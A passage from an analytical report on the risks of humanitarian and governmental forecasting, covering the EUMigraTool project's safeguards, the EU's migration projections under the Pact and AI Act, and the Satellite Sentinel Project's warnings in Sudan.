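| User vetting | Reviewed each applicant's organisation, work email, website and phone number, then assigned a role | Access by unsuitable organisations |
| Secure login and logs | Required a code from the user's phone and recorded all activity | Break-ins and unnoticed misuse |
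| Limits on detail | Kept personal data out of the forecasts and gave national totals | Identification of individual migrants |
| Terms of use and training | Made applicants accept terms and offered guides and workshops | Misuse and excessive trust in weak forecasts |
| Impact assessments | Reviewed human rights, data protection and AI risks | Discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Outside advisers | Appointed an ethics board, a data protection adviser and a gender committee | Risks that the developers missed or ignored |

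The limits on detail protected individuals but did little to prevent the group harm that Wiewiórowski described in the EASO case.

User vetting and logs were also limited. As Stavropoulos and colleagues admitted, the project could see what people did inside the tool but could not control what they did with the results. An approved charity could pass a forecast to a ministry, and the log would record only an ordinary visit. Some sharing was planned. Charities told the developers they would use forecasts to ask funders for larger budgets, and some funders may be public bodies.

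The terms of use may have been unfinished when the first version came out in February 2022. Applicants had to tick a box to accept them, but the document describing this requirement also includes a recommendation that terms of use "must be developed".

Every six months, the developers published open reports on the main trends in the forecasts, partly for policymakers, who could not use the tool itself. Authorities therefore got some of the information, though later and in less detail. This was a reasonable compromise, but it means the claim that the tool served "only and exclusively" humanitarian purposes is too strong.

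### Warnings from inside the project

The ethics board had three outside members. Its report for the project's second year (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022, in *GEN-Requirement No.6*) shows that it asked in late 2021 how the developers would reduce the risk of misuse. In mid-2022 it told them to draw up a plan for audits, which the data protection adviser had already requested. It also objected to the developers' habit of answering concerns about bias and accuracy with a disclaimer.

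Most of the board's requests concerned errors, bias and unclear explanations. None of the recommendations in its report specifically addresses a border agency obtaining the forecasts. In August 2022 the board called its overall evaluation "very positive" and praised the project's "strong safeguards", but also asked for more safeguards.

A month earlier, Disclose's investigation *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) had given the public a much darker account, quoting internal reports from January and June 2021. One warned that people could misuse the tool's information for "stigmatising, discriminating, harassing, or intimidating individuals". The other listed the risks that EU countries would "create ghettos of migrants", that authorities would identify and punish people for irregularities, and that hate speech would increase in areas where residents learned that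 migrants were coming.

The consortium replied that the documents were drafts that the European Commission had not approved. This is plausible, because *Report on the ITFLOWS Regulatory Model* (Teodoro, Guillén and Casanovas, 2021) lists a version from June 2021 and another from June 2022, after a Commission review. The project also published its risk assessment, which appeared in the university's catalogue 12 days before the article came out. The people who wrote these warnings had the job of finding risks, so the warnings alone do not show that the project was reckless, though ignoring them would have been.

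Alexandra Xanthaki, a law professor at Brunel University London, said this was happening. At an online meeting in September 2021, she complained that her team had spent six months on a human rights report and that "what the tech members are saying is: we're not taking it into account." Disclose calls her a member of the ethics board, but the project's documents name three other people as the board and list her as a researcher, which means she was criticising colleagues on a project she knew from the inside.

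Her complaint came before the developers released the tool, and according to later documents, they answered long questionnaires from the ethics staff. But on at least one point they do not seem to have taken the advice. In 2022 they argued that their data did not need quality checks because it came from trusted sources. Both the ethics staff and the data protection adviser told them to check it anyway. Two years later, Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos repeated the argument almost word for word. This concerns accuracy more than coercion, but it supports her claim that the technical team did not always listen.

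### Frontex's interest

Frontex, the EU border agency, followed the project from early on. The agency's web page *ITFLOWS* (2021) gives the project's main aim as accurate predictions of "irregular migration flows", and mentions reception and integration but not charities. According to Disclose, Frontex also supplied data and named ITFLOWS in 2021 as one of the EU research projects with the most "potential".

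The project also promoted its work at a workshop organised by Frontex, according to *Preliminary Exploitation Plan* (Pappa, Gogolos and Kalampokis, 2022). The slides reproduced in the plan show migration from Syria to the EU and present the tool's ability to predict both migration and tension. The developers were showing the tool to the kind of organisation that they had decided not to serve. However, there is nothing wrong with explaining a research project to a public agency, and Frontex did not need an account to attend.

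Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who also works on forecasts, sat on the board of users that advised the project. He told Disclose there was a big risk that the information would reach governments that would "use it to throw up more barbed wire".

### The case for withdrawing the tool

In late September 2022, civil society groups called on the project to abandon the tool, according to *Criticism over research EU Commission funds platform to predict migration flows* (2022). Thirteen organisations, including Statewatch, Privacy International and Homo Digitalis, and six researchers signed Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*. They accepted that the developers had good intentions and meant the tool only for charities and municipalities, but feared it would become an instrument "not of protection, but rather of coercion".

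They thought the safeguards could not keep governments and EU agencies from exploiting the forecasts to stop people at borders. They also argued that Europe treats migrants badly because it criminalises migration, and that better information would not change this. Even if nobody misused the tool, they thought it would help make migration forecasting seem acceptable. They also urged the developers not to build a system that lawmakers might soon restrict under the EU's AI Act. Access Now, the digital rights group that hosted the letter, added in a separate statement, *Stop the EUMigraTool rollout*, that misuse could breach non-refoulement, the legal ban on returning people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.

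Blasi Casagran had already told Disclose that nobody would misuse the software. She expected it to help migrants enter the EU because countries would use their resources better. Oxfam saw no risk that the tool would help Frontex. The Italian Red Cross said the grant agreement named Frontex only as a source of open data, not as a user.

These replies mostly relied on the rule about who could log in, and two of the organisations had weakened that rule. The Italian Red Cross, which had interviewed 30 migrants for the project, told Disclose that the Italian authorities would use the information to analyse migration routes and people's reasons for travelling. Oxfam Italy said the data would be useful to political leaders in the countries that receive the most migrants. Both may have had better reception of migrants in mind, but they expected governments to benefit from the project's findings.

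The campaigners probably exaggerated how much the tool would add to what governments knew. Its main data came from Eurostat, GDELT and Google, and its developers published their methods. Sweden already had its own migration forecasts, as Tschalaer and colleagues mention, and Germany was developing some. For such governments, *q* (the added chance of a road closure in the invented example) was probably low, so withdrawing the tool would have protected few people from those governments. The argument about making forecasting acceptable does not depend on *q*, but is much harder to test.

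### What the project's own researchers concluded

In *Migration Predictions with a Pinch of Salt*, Xanthaki and her colleagues later took a position between the two sides. They accepted that trusted organisations such as UNHCR and Save the Children could use forecasts to help people. But they argued that state and EU agencies should have no direct access to forecasting tools for migration control or border security, because no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. They also doubted that better preparation was the real reason EU governments fund migration forecasting.

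This would still allow governments some protective uses. The paper cites Slovakia and Poland, whose authorities used tracking data from the UN's migration agency to help displaced Ukrainians. But this adds little to EUMigraTool's existing protections, since the developers already gave border agencies no accounts. Those agencies could still gain access indirectly, through a charity, a public report or a rebuilt copy of the model.

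The paper describes the forecasts as both unreliable and dangerous, and they can be both. An inaccurate forecast would be a poor guide to where to send patrols, but a minister who already wants to close a border can quote an alarming number even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Feared misuse and documented misuse

None of these sources documents a case in which an authority used EUMigraTool against migrants. Disclose showed that insiders had warned of misuse and that Frontex was interested in the tool. The open letter describes what could happen. Tschalaer and colleagues list detention, illegal pushbacks at borders, hate speech and cuts to services among the dangers of migration technology in general, but do not link any of these harms to an EUMigraTool forecast.

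The lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The tool was a prototype, and only 17 charities tested it, according to Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos (CORDIS gives 20). Governments had little time to misuse it and could often get similar information elsewhere. The developers also could not track the forecasts outside the website, so they might not have noticed misuse.

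There is also little evidence that the tool has helped. In surveys, many charities expected it to help them plan, for instance so that they could find interpreters or arrange legal advice before people arrived. Others said they could not respond within a month. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos report these expectations but give no example of a charity that helped more people by changing its plans in response to a forecast.

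### After the funding ended

By the end of the project in 2023, the tool had passed trials in Spain, Italy and Greece but needed more money and development. The developers did not want to charge charities that depend on donations. At a workshop that June, a few of the charities suggested forming a partnership to support the tool. The developers also tried to merge the tool with Foresight. The Danish Refugee Council was interested at first, but its headquarters could not take on another project.

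Most of the other forecasting tools that EUMigraTool's developers considered belonged to governments. The developers decided against merging with any of these because it would have opened EUMigraTool to users they had chosen to exclude. This decision is the clearest sign that they took the purpose limitation seriously, but it also left them without an obvious way to keep the tool running. In a paper accepted in March 2024 and published that December, they wrote that its future was "on hold". A directory of public-interest technology, Civic Tech Field Guide's *EUMigraTool (EMT)* (2025), now lists it as "put to rest".

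It is unclear whether anyone can still use EUMigraTool. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos wrote that registered users could see forecasts on the website, but that the code remained private. They did not say how many accounts were still active, or who would update the data and review new applications. Without regular updates, the forecasts would soon be of little use to charities or border forces.

The safeguards have no clear enforcer either. Teodoro and colleagues planned for monitoring and enforcement to last until the project ended. The developers promised that the ethics boards would stay on and carry out regular audits "once the EMT is finalized and ready to use", but the developers stopped work before that point. If someone revived the website, it is not clear who would check that its users were still charities. A government that rebuilt the model from the published methods and public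 data would not need an account, so it would never have to accept the terms of use.

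## The EU's official migration forecasts and the law that covers them

The European Commission forecasts migration for EU governments, which EUMigraTool's developers tried to keep from using their tool. Governments need such forecasts to plan both shelter and border control, and the Commission has always intended both uses. A rule that confined the forecasts to their original purposes would therefore not prevent governments from using them against migrants.

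### The AI tool that stalled

In 2020 the Commission's home affairs department asked the consultancy Ecorys whether AI could forecast irregular migration to and within the EU. Ecorys' *Feasibility study on a forecasting and early warning tool for migration* (2021) considers forecasts from one week to three months ahead, which would help the Commission and EU countries plan capacity and "other border management aspects".

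Ecorys distinguished broad forecasts from narrow ones. A broad forecast might estimate whether irregular arrivals at the EU's borders will rise, fall or stay level six months from now. That could alert politicians but would not help much in deciding where to send staff. A narrow forecast might estimate how many people will cross into Greece without a visa next month. Greece could use that number to prepare beds or post guards, and Ecorys noted that it would also inform cooperation with Turkey.

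Three years later, the Commission still had no such tool. *Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023), a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), suggests two reasons. It was unclear what the tool would add to the models Frontex and the EU asylum agency were already developing, and several Commission departments were competing to forecast migration. The Commission planned another study and a trial on one route.

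Angenendt and his colleagues spoke to 26 people from German ministries, EU bodies, research projects and charities. They describe three uses for migration forecasts:

- **Reception:** preparing housing, medical care, school places and staff to process asylum claims.
- **Border control:** deciding where to put guards, drones and cameras, and what to ask of countries along the route.
- **Aid planning:** preparing food, shelter and money for people displaced outside the EU.

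Angenendt and colleagues write that European border control currently aims, in general, to deter unwanted arrivals. It can also protect people, for instance if patrols rescue them at sea or extra guards make sure that asylum claims are registered. Using forecasts for border control also creates the strongest demand for geographical detail, because a government has to know which part of a border to put cameras on.

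The study found that forecasts worked poorly for the first two uses and that none of the EU tools was ready. The EU asylum agency considered its model's numbers too unreliable to share even with the Commission or EU governments, so it told them only which causes of migration were becoming more important. Forecasts for aid agencies were more useful because they usually covered one country or region and a shorter period. These conclusions come mostly from interviews and documents, since the researchers did not test the models against each other.

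### How a projection affects money and relocations

The Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of EU laws adopted in May 2024, requires the European Commission to publish a report by 15 October each year that includes a projection for the coming year and the expected number of arrivals by sea. The Commission published the first report on 11 November 2025. It began the second annual cycle on 6 November 2026, according to its *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle* (2026).

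The Commission uses the report to decide which countries are under "migratory pressure" and can therefore receive help from other EU countries. This decision depends mainly on past figures. *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, from the European Commission, lists Greece because it had over 60,000 illegal border crossings and over 70,000 asylum applications in the year to June 2025, the most in the EU relative to its population and economy. It lists Italy and Spain because each took in about 40 percent of the nearly 97,000 people brought ashore after rescues. The milder label, "at risk of migratory pressure", depends more on what could happen. Bulgaria and Croatia received it partly because a large rise in arrivals could overwhelm systems that were already strained.

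The projection matters more when the Commission proposes how much help the countries under pressure should get. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) takes account of past and projected arrivals, the share of applicants who receive protection and the share of people ordered to leave who do so. By law, the Commission must put the annual need at no less than 30,000 relocations of asylum seekers and €600 million, so in a year with few arrivals this minimum may matter more than the forecast.

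Each country's share of the total depends half on its population and half on the size of its economy. A country with 10 percent of the EU's people and 6 percent of its economic output would owe 8 percent. Countries can contribute by taking in asylum seekers, paying, or offering other help, such as equipment or staff. The Council, where national ministers meet, makes the final decision. Governments have opposing interests in the projection because a high one supports a larger claim by Greece and a larger contribution from Sweden or Portugal.

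The table compares the 2025 report with the second cycle, as described in The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026).

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal border crossings | Down 35% in the year to June 2025 | Down by more than a third in the first half of 2026 |
| Under pressure | Greece, Cyprus, Italy, Spain | The same four |
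| At risk of pressure | 12 countries | 15 countries |
| Able to ask for a smaller contribution | Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Croatia, Austria, Poland | The same six |

Crossings fell sharply, but the number of countries at risk rose. The two trends may be consistent, because the Commission also considers asylum applications, movement between EU countries, Ukrainian refugees and the danger that Russia or Belarus will push migrants across the border. Still, they show that a forecast can fall without governments thinking they are under less pressure. Ministers reached a political agreement on contributions for 2027 on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026).

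The money can pay for shelters and asylum offices, but also for border management and for projects outside the EU that aim to reduce irregular arrivals and increase returns. The Commission's calculation of the need for 2026 also took account of staff EU agencies had already sent to the four countries under pressure. The asylum agency had 770 there and Frontex had about 1,400. Some of the Frontex staff help with rescues and registration, so the two figures can't be read as separate counts of staff for protection and staff for coercion.

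### Who can see the numbers

The Commission published its projection for 2026 without figures. It expected arrivals to be lower than in 2024 on all the main routes, and the central Mediterranean to remain the busiest. The details are in a separate document that the Commission classified as "EU Restricted". It also withheld its most detailed statistics because publishing them could hamper the work of the Commission and EU agencies.

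These access restrictions are the reverse of EUMigraTool's. Governments can see the detailed projection, but a charity deciding how many blankets to buy for Crete learns only that traffic on the eastern Mediterranean route will probably fall.

Secrecy also has some benefits for migrants. Politicians cannot quote an alarming number they have not seen, and smugglers cannot use the projection to look for less closely watched routes. But the governments that receive the document can still use it coercively.

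The forecast is also closely tied to enforcement. The Commission's published explanation attributes the expected fall in arrivals partly to stronger border protection and cooperation with countries such as Tunisia and Mauritania, so the Commission was partly forecasting the success of its own policies. If Mauritania stops more boats, the forecast becomes more accurate, even if the people on board needed asylum.

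### The forecasting method, step by step

The 2025 projection builds on a method from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method, which was designed for the annual report. Claudio Bosco, Umberto Minora, Julia Pingsdorf and Roberto Cortinovis work at the centre, and their co-author Daniele de Rigo belongs to the Maieutike Research Initiative in Milan.

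They forecast the total number of illegal border crossings over the next 12 months on five routes: the western, central and eastern Mediterranean, the western Balkans, and the Atlantic route from West Africa to the Canary Islands. They use monthly figures that Frontex has published since 2009. These figures count detections, so they include the same person each time he or she is caught and leave out undetected crossings. More patrols can raise the figures by catching more people or lower them by deterring crossings.

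An earlier version of the model relied only on data and was not consistently accurate. The new one adds the judgment of migration analysts. They consider wars, economic conditions and smuggling, then say whether they expect a route to be stable, moderately unstable or unstable. The modellers turn this into a number by comparing crossings with *s*, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of past figures for the same calendar month:

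- 0 if crossings are below *s*
- 0.5 if they are at least *s* but below 2*s*
- 1 if they are 2*s* or more

If *s* is 5,000 for July on some route, a value of 0.5 means that analysts expect between 5,000 and 10,000 crossings that month. They can also choose values in between, or above 1 if they expect something unprecedented.

A neural network estimates the crossings from this number, the year and the month. To get a range, the team runs 100 versions of the network, drops the highest and lowest tenth of their estimates and randomly recombines the rest into 10,000 possible years. The lowest and highest yearly totals become the forecast. This range mostly reflects how much the networks' estimates differ. If the analysts have missed a coming war, all the estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

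### What the error figures measure

Bosco and colleagues tested the method on the period from February 2021 to August 2024. They made 32 forecasts for each route, starting one month apart, and trained the model only on data from before each forecast began. The table gives the results. The last column shows how often the range was right when the team rounded the analysts' number to 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Route | Total within range, out of 32 | Average error, crossings | Average error, percent | Within range after rounding, out of 32 |
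|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 89 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 2,213 | 2 | 23 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 189 | 0.5 | 31 |
| Western Balkans | 19 | 4,936 | 4 | 10 |
| West African | 20 | 1,570 | 3.5 | 19 |

The test that produced errors of 4 percent or less, a year ahead, was much easier than a real forecast, because no analysts took part. The team calculated what analysts should have said from the crossings that actually happened, then averaged these answers over each half-year to make them less precise. In the July example, this is like giving the model a range, 5,000 to 10,000, that is known to contain the answer. In a real forecast, an error that small would be a large improvement on the models that the German institute described.

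The paper discloses this and calls it a simulation. It also tests less exact input, but even the rounded version comes from the real outcome. No test covers analysts who are wrong, such as a group that expected calm just before crossings from Tunisia surged in 2023.

The error figures also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the team measured each error from the nearest edge of the range. If the forecast is 20,000 to 40,000 and the real number is 42,000, the error is 2,000, although the middle of the range is 12,000 too low. If the real number falls inside the range, the error is zero, which lowers the average. On the western Balkan route, the real number fell outside the range in 13 forecasts, by an average of about 12,000 crossings.

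The 32 forecasts overlap too much to count as 32 separate tests. Neighbouring forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, and the whole test period contains only three full, non-overlapping years. One unusual year can therefore produce a long run of successes or failures.

When the team gave the model the correct category for every month, its range for the western Balkans still missed the real total in 14 of 32 cases. Crossings there more than doubled in 2021 and again in 2022, then fell in 2023, perhaps because of tighter border controls. The model had trouble predicting large changes even when given their approximate size.

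### Whether forecasts have improved since 2023

These results do not overturn the German institute's finding. They show that a model can turn a good expert judgment into a reasonable annual total, but not that experts can supply that judgment, which is the difficult part. Bosco and colleagues also don't compare their results with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year.

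Comparing the Commission's published projections with what happened is a better test. So far, the 2026 projection looks right about the direction, since crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of the year. But it was easy to get right, because crossings had already fallen by 26 percent in 2025 and would have had to rise by about 35 percent in 2026 just to return to the 2024 level.

Local changes also differed sharply from the totals. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reports Commission figures showing that irregular crossings to Greece fell by 23 percent, but rose by 105 percent to Crete and by 33 percent in Evros, on the land border with Turkey. Someone who planned shelters on Crete from the forecast for the whole route would have prepared for a decline and faced twice as many arrivals. The restricted document may contain more detail, but outsiders cannot check whether it included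 a warning about these local increases.

In 2023, Angenendt and colleagues found that governments had no established way to feed forecasts into decisions. The Pact has since created one, and a projection now helps determine how much money and how many relocations the Commission proposes. It is less clear whether forecasting has become more accurate.

### Political uses and ordinary planning

Angenendt and colleagues argue that governments kept paying for poor forecasts because forecasts are politically useful even when they are inaccurate. They can justify a decision that a minister has already made, or give the impression that the government is in control. They can also help an agency compete for influence and money. Frontex, for example, collects information on irregular migration and uses it to win support for its own expansion. Aid organisations also use forecasts to raise funds.

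This argument rests on what officials and other insiders told the researchers, so it cannot show how often politics outweighs accuracy. But it does point to a weakness in the Commission's method. The analysts' judgment draws partly on the views of Frontex and the EU asylum agency, and both could benefit from a forecast of more arrivals. There is no evidence that either has pushed a number up. If one did, its preference would pass through the neural network and look like a technical result, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the projection is classified.

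The case for state planning is still strong because governments, unlike charities, are legally obliged to house asylum seekers, provide basic medical care, send children to school and examine their claims. If governments don't prepare, people sleep outside and wait longer for decisions. After 2015, the German migration office began training staff from other departments to process asylum claims when applications rise sharply. With a reliable forecast, the office would know when to move these staff to asylum work and back.

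Governments can also make more use of advance notice than the small charities that tested EUMigraTool, because a government with a year's warning can open a reception centre. The solidarity system can also help asylum seekers directly by moving them from crowded centres in Greece or Cyprus to countries with more room. A complete ban on government forecasting would put these benefits at risk, and border forces would still have patrol reports and surveillance.

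But better forecasts may not be the most urgent need. Angenendt and colleagues point out that there were plenty of signs in 2015 that more refugees would leave Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey for Europe, but politicians paid too little attention to these signs. The researchers recommend spending more on the underlying data than on one new tool after another, and giving priority to emergency relief and development aid.

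### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems whose uses are on a high-risk list. The final list has four entries for migration: lie detectors and similar tools, systems that assess the risk a person poses, systems that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, and systems that detect or identify people. All four concern individuals. A forecast that 40,000 people will reach Greece is not on the list, although the neural network behind it would probably count as AI.

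The European Parliament had wanted to include such forecasts. Its negotiating position of June 2023 listed AI systems that migration authorities or EU bodies use to predict trends in migration and border crossings. That description fits the Commission's projection almost exactly, but negotiators dropped the entry. Angenendt and colleagues wrote that October that the talks had largely ignored the risks of data about groups. This overlooked part of what Parliament had proposed, but it turned out to describe the final law fairly.

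If forecasts were on the list, their developers would have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. Before using a system, public bodies would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm. This assessment would matter most for aggregate forecasts, because it covers harm to groups even when no personal data are involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which stopped the asylum agency's social media monitoring, would oversee the Commission's compliance.

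Listing forecasts as high-risk would still not have prevented coercive use, because a government could meet all these duties and then use an accurate forecast to close a crossing. The public might also learn little, since high-risk migration systems are recorded in a non-public section of the EU's register. Parliament's version also applied only to systems that posed a significant risk, and the Commission could have argued that a forecast of the yearly total for a whole route did not.

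The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law if they fall within an area already covered, such as migration, and are at least as risky as the existing entries. If it considered adding migration forecasts, it would be deciding whether to regulate its own forecasts.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. A delay would mean that the Act's protections start later for a Nigerian whose visa application an AI system helps to assess. It would not affect a forecast of how many Nigerians will arrive next year, because the duties do not cover such forecasts.

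## Conflict warnings that the warring parties could read: satellite monitoring in Sudan

The EU's official forecasts cover whole countries or sea routes. The Satellite Sentinel Project published much more detailed warnings about Sudan in 2011 and 2012, with images of individual army bases, new roads and burned villages. It posted them online, where both the army and the rebels fighting it could read them. The project could not prevent this by keeping its warnings secret, because it wanted the army to know that people were watching.

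### How the project began

Sudan's civil war between north and south killed about two million people before it ended in 2005. The south was due to vote on independence in January 2011, and many people feared that the vote would restart the war, especially in the border regions of Abyei, South Kordofan and Blue Nile. The actor George Clooney visited Abyei in October 2010 with John Prendergast, a founder of the American campaign group the Enough Project. They launched the satellite project on 29 December, 11 days before the vote.

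*Making the World a Witness*, the Satellite Sentinel Project's report on its first 18 months, describes who did what. George Clooney and his charity, Not On Our Watch, gave about $2 million. DigitalGlobe, a satellite company, donated images covering more than 300,000 square kilometres. Analysts at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, a university research centre, wrote the project's reports until June 2012, with help from students who sometimes worked through the night. The Enough Project publicised the reports.

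The project aimed to warn civilians of attacks, record destruction for later investigations, and dissuade both governments from going back to war, according to a podcast page on iVoox. Each aim requires a different audience. Residents of a threatened town have to hear a warning in time to leave. Investigators can use the records years later. A warning can deter an army only if its commanders see it.

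### From satellite image to warning

*While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013), an assessment of the project's impact by five of its former staff, describes how they logged reports from the news, aid agencies and other sources and marked each with a time and a place. Where reports clustered, they asked for new satellite images and compared them with older ones. If an object looked like a tank, they measured it, checked the measurements against public information on Sudan's weapons, and wrote that it was "consistent with" that type of tank. They knew they could not be certain without someone on the ground.

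Nathaniel Raymond, who directed the project's operations, described its methods in The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, a 2023 interview. The team used no AI. It used string, markers and a laminated map to work out how far bombers could fly. It used anthropology books from the 1930s and 1950s to guess which paths attackers might take, since herders had moved cattle along the same paths for generations. It also pointed satellites at places that aid workers and peacekeepers could not enter, because troops were likely to be gathering there. The analysts once mistook a herd of longhorn cattle for infantry moving through a mountain pass, until a colleague from a satellite company corrected them.

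The Satellite Sentinel Project aimed to publish within 24 to 36 hours of an image being taken. At first it released reports at about 7 a.m. in East Africa, so that they would make the morning news and reach people in danger. Its strongest warning was the "human security alert", which *Siege* (2012) defines as evidence that an armed group is building up forces, roads or supplies in a way that shows "either the intent and/or the ability" to attack, displace or detain civilians or restrict their movement. Satellites can show ability much more easily than intent. An army near a border often has the ability to attack, so the project could issue an alert under this definition even if no one had ordered an attack.

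### The forecast of the attack on Abyei

The project's best-known forecast concerned Abyei, which both north and south claimed. In seven reports between January and April 2011, the analysts described signs that Sudan's army was about to invade. The army was building raised roads towards Abyei that tanks could use in the rainy season. The roads ran through areas with no major oil production, so they were probably not meant for the oil industry. The army also built a fuel depot at a nearby airstrip and later stationed attack helicopters there. In early March, forces allied with the government burned three villages.

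On 19 May, southern forces reportedly ambushed a convoy of northern soldiers and their UN escorts. The northern army bombed several villages and seized Abyei town two days later. The invasion drove out the local Ngok Dinka, about 110,000 people. Looters took 800 tonnes of food from aid agencies, enough to feed 50,000 people for three months. Rebecca Hamilton, a journalist covering Sudan, called the invasion "perhaps the most clearly forecast crisis in history".

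Accounts differ on how early the forecast came. *Making the World a Witness* puts it at nearly two months before the invasion, Charlie Clements of Harvard's Carr Center said six weeks, and Raymond told The Record two to three weeks. The estimates may refer to different reports, since the project published evidence on 22 March, 7 April and 25 April. Even three weeks would have given diplomats time to press Sudan's government, or aid agencies time to move food out of Abyei.

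Judging by their titles, about half of the project's 28 reports covered attacks, looting or graves, and the rest covered troops, roads and weapons that might lead to an attack. The table shows four of the project's main warnings.

| Warning | What the images showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abyei, March and April 2011 | New military roads, burned villages, tanks and helicopters within range | The army seized the town on 21 May |
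| South Kordofan, 26 May 2011 | Infantry and artillery apparently preparing to leave their barracks | The army attacked the city of Kadugli from 5 June |
| Kurmuk, 23 September 2011 | A brigade or larger force within about 64 km | The army captured the town on 2 November |
| Kauda Valley, 25 January 2012 | Military roads within 10 km of completion and a longer airstrip | The project recorded no capture of the valley by June 2012 |

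This is a good record but not a proper test of accuracy, because the project gave no probabilities and did not count its false alarms, and attacks were common in all of these areas. The Kauda warning also shows why such forecasts are hard to score. The analysts thought the army's preparations there looked almost identical to those before the invasion of Abyei. No assault came, perhaps because the rebels were too strong, the rains arrived or the army knew that people were watching. If the warning did deter the army, it would look like a false alarm, as the Akobo forecast did.

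### Two reports and a kidnapping

When the south became independent in July 2011, Sudan's army was already fighting the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North (SPLM-N), rebels in South Kordofan who had sided with the south in the civil war. About 200,000 people remained in the rebels' territory in the Nuba Mountains, many sheltering in caves.

*Siege*, published on 25 January 2012, described the roads that the army needed to bring tanks into the Kauda Valley, a rebel stronghold. A Satellite Sentinel Project press release added that the army had lengthened an airstrip about 50 kilometres away by 700 metres, to 1,800 metres, which was long enough for bombers. Families in the valley could use this information to decide when to leave, but a rebel commander could also use it to decide where to stop the tanks, or to attack the road crews before they finished.

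The Satellite Sentinel Project published *Chokepoint* (2012) two days later. *Chokepoint* reported that the army had at least a battalion in Toroge, a town on the main road that civilians used to reach Yida, a refugee camp in South Sudan with at least 24,000 people. Its images were labelled to show fortifications, artillery and armoured vehicles. Families planning to flee mainly needed to know that soldiers controlled the road, but the rebels could also use the images to learn where the artillery was.

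On 28 January, rebels seized 29 Chinese workers who were building a road in the same state. Another 17 had escaped and one was missing, according to a Chinese official quoted in The World's *Chinese workers kidnapped by Sudan rebels in South Kordofan*. A rebel spokesman told Reuters that his side took the workers after a battle and was holding them for their own safety, but the army told Reuters that there had been no battle and that the rebels had attacked the company's compound (Laessing and Abdelaziz, 2012, *Sudan rebels holding 29 Chinese workers*). The workers went free on 7 February with help from the Red Cross, according to World Politics Review's *Sudan Kidnappings Raise the Heat on China Over High-Risk Investments*.

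Rebels captured road workers three days after a widely publicised report on military road building. The timing looks suspicious, but no causal link has been shown. Neither *Making the World a Witness* nor the 2013 assessment mentions the workers, although the staff wrote in the assessment about the risks of publishing.

The place where the workers were captured does not fit *Chokepoint*. AFP's *UN says 30,000 fled recent Sudan fighting* (2012) reports that the rebels said they captured the workers after destroying an army convoy between the towns of Rashad and El Abbasiya, which are in a different part of the state from Toroge. *Siege* is a closer match because it concerned road building, but neither the press release nor the summary in *Brewing Siege*, by the Enough Project's Zapata (2012), mentions the road between those two towns.

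The rebels also had reasons to attack the roads that did not depend on the satellite report. In October 2011 the state's governor, Ahmed Haroun, had publicly called the road projects "the weapon for defeating the enemies". A road crew of nearly 50 people is also hard to hide from fighters who live nearby. As in the invented example earlier, the attack might have happened anyway, and the report may not have raised the chance of it at all. Showing that it did would require evidence that the rebels who planned the attack had read the report and learned something from it.

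### What the rebels already knew

*Satellites Capture Battle for Control of Main Refugee Route Out of Sudan* (Zapata, 2012) cites witnesses who said that rebels attacked the army at Toroge at 5 a.m. on 25 January. *Chokepoint* came out two days later, so it could not have caused the attack. The rebels almost certainly knew that the army was in Toroge, because the army had announced that it had captured the town on 1 December.

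The army held Toroge with about 2,000 soldiers and 1,000 reinforcements, and the number of refugees reaching Yida dropped to very few. The rebels reportedly took the town back on 27 February. The labelled images showed where the army had placed its guns a month earlier, which could have helped the rebels, but there is no evidence that the rebels used the images.

Sudan's army accused the project of informing the rebels and called its work "a hostile operation". Raymond denied this in ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan*. He said the project was impartial, published no GPS coordinates, and showed army positions only when they threatened civilians.

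Leaving out the coordinates gave little protection. *Chokepoint* named the town, gave its distance from Buram and Yida, and marked the army's position beside the road, so a reader with an ordinary online map could have found the position. The rule about threats to civilians did not help much either, because it covered whether the public had a good reason to know about a base but not what an enemy could do with the information. A base that blocks an escape route is also an obvious military target.

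### How the army responded

Sudan's army seems to have learned more from the reports than the rebels did. *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (Global Brief, 2012), an essay by Raymond and two colleagues from the project, describes a 2011 report that showed helicopter gunships at an airbase. Within three hours of the report's release, the gunships had apparently moved elsewhere. Sudan's government denounced the project twice that day. Soldiers also began to camouflage or cover their vehicles soon after a report revealed where they were, and the project believed that someone had hidden a mass grave under a water tower.

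A commander who moves helicopters because published satellite images show them may launch fewer attacks from that base, which would be a small success for deterrence. He may also be moving them somewhere harder to see. If armies respond to accurate reports by hiding their forces, each report makes the next one harder to produce, and later warnings may be less accurate.

The essay appeared in February 2012, soon after the two January reports. Its authors asked whether crisis mappers sometimes give "bad actors" useful intelligence, and what happens to vulnerable civilians if the data are wrong. They also asked, "What happens to them if the data is right?" They warned that even a map of food distribution points or clinics could attract attackers. They wanted crisis mappers to agree on professional standards, as aid agencies did after relief supplies in refugee camps fed people who had carried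 out the Rwandan genocide.

### The staff's own verdict

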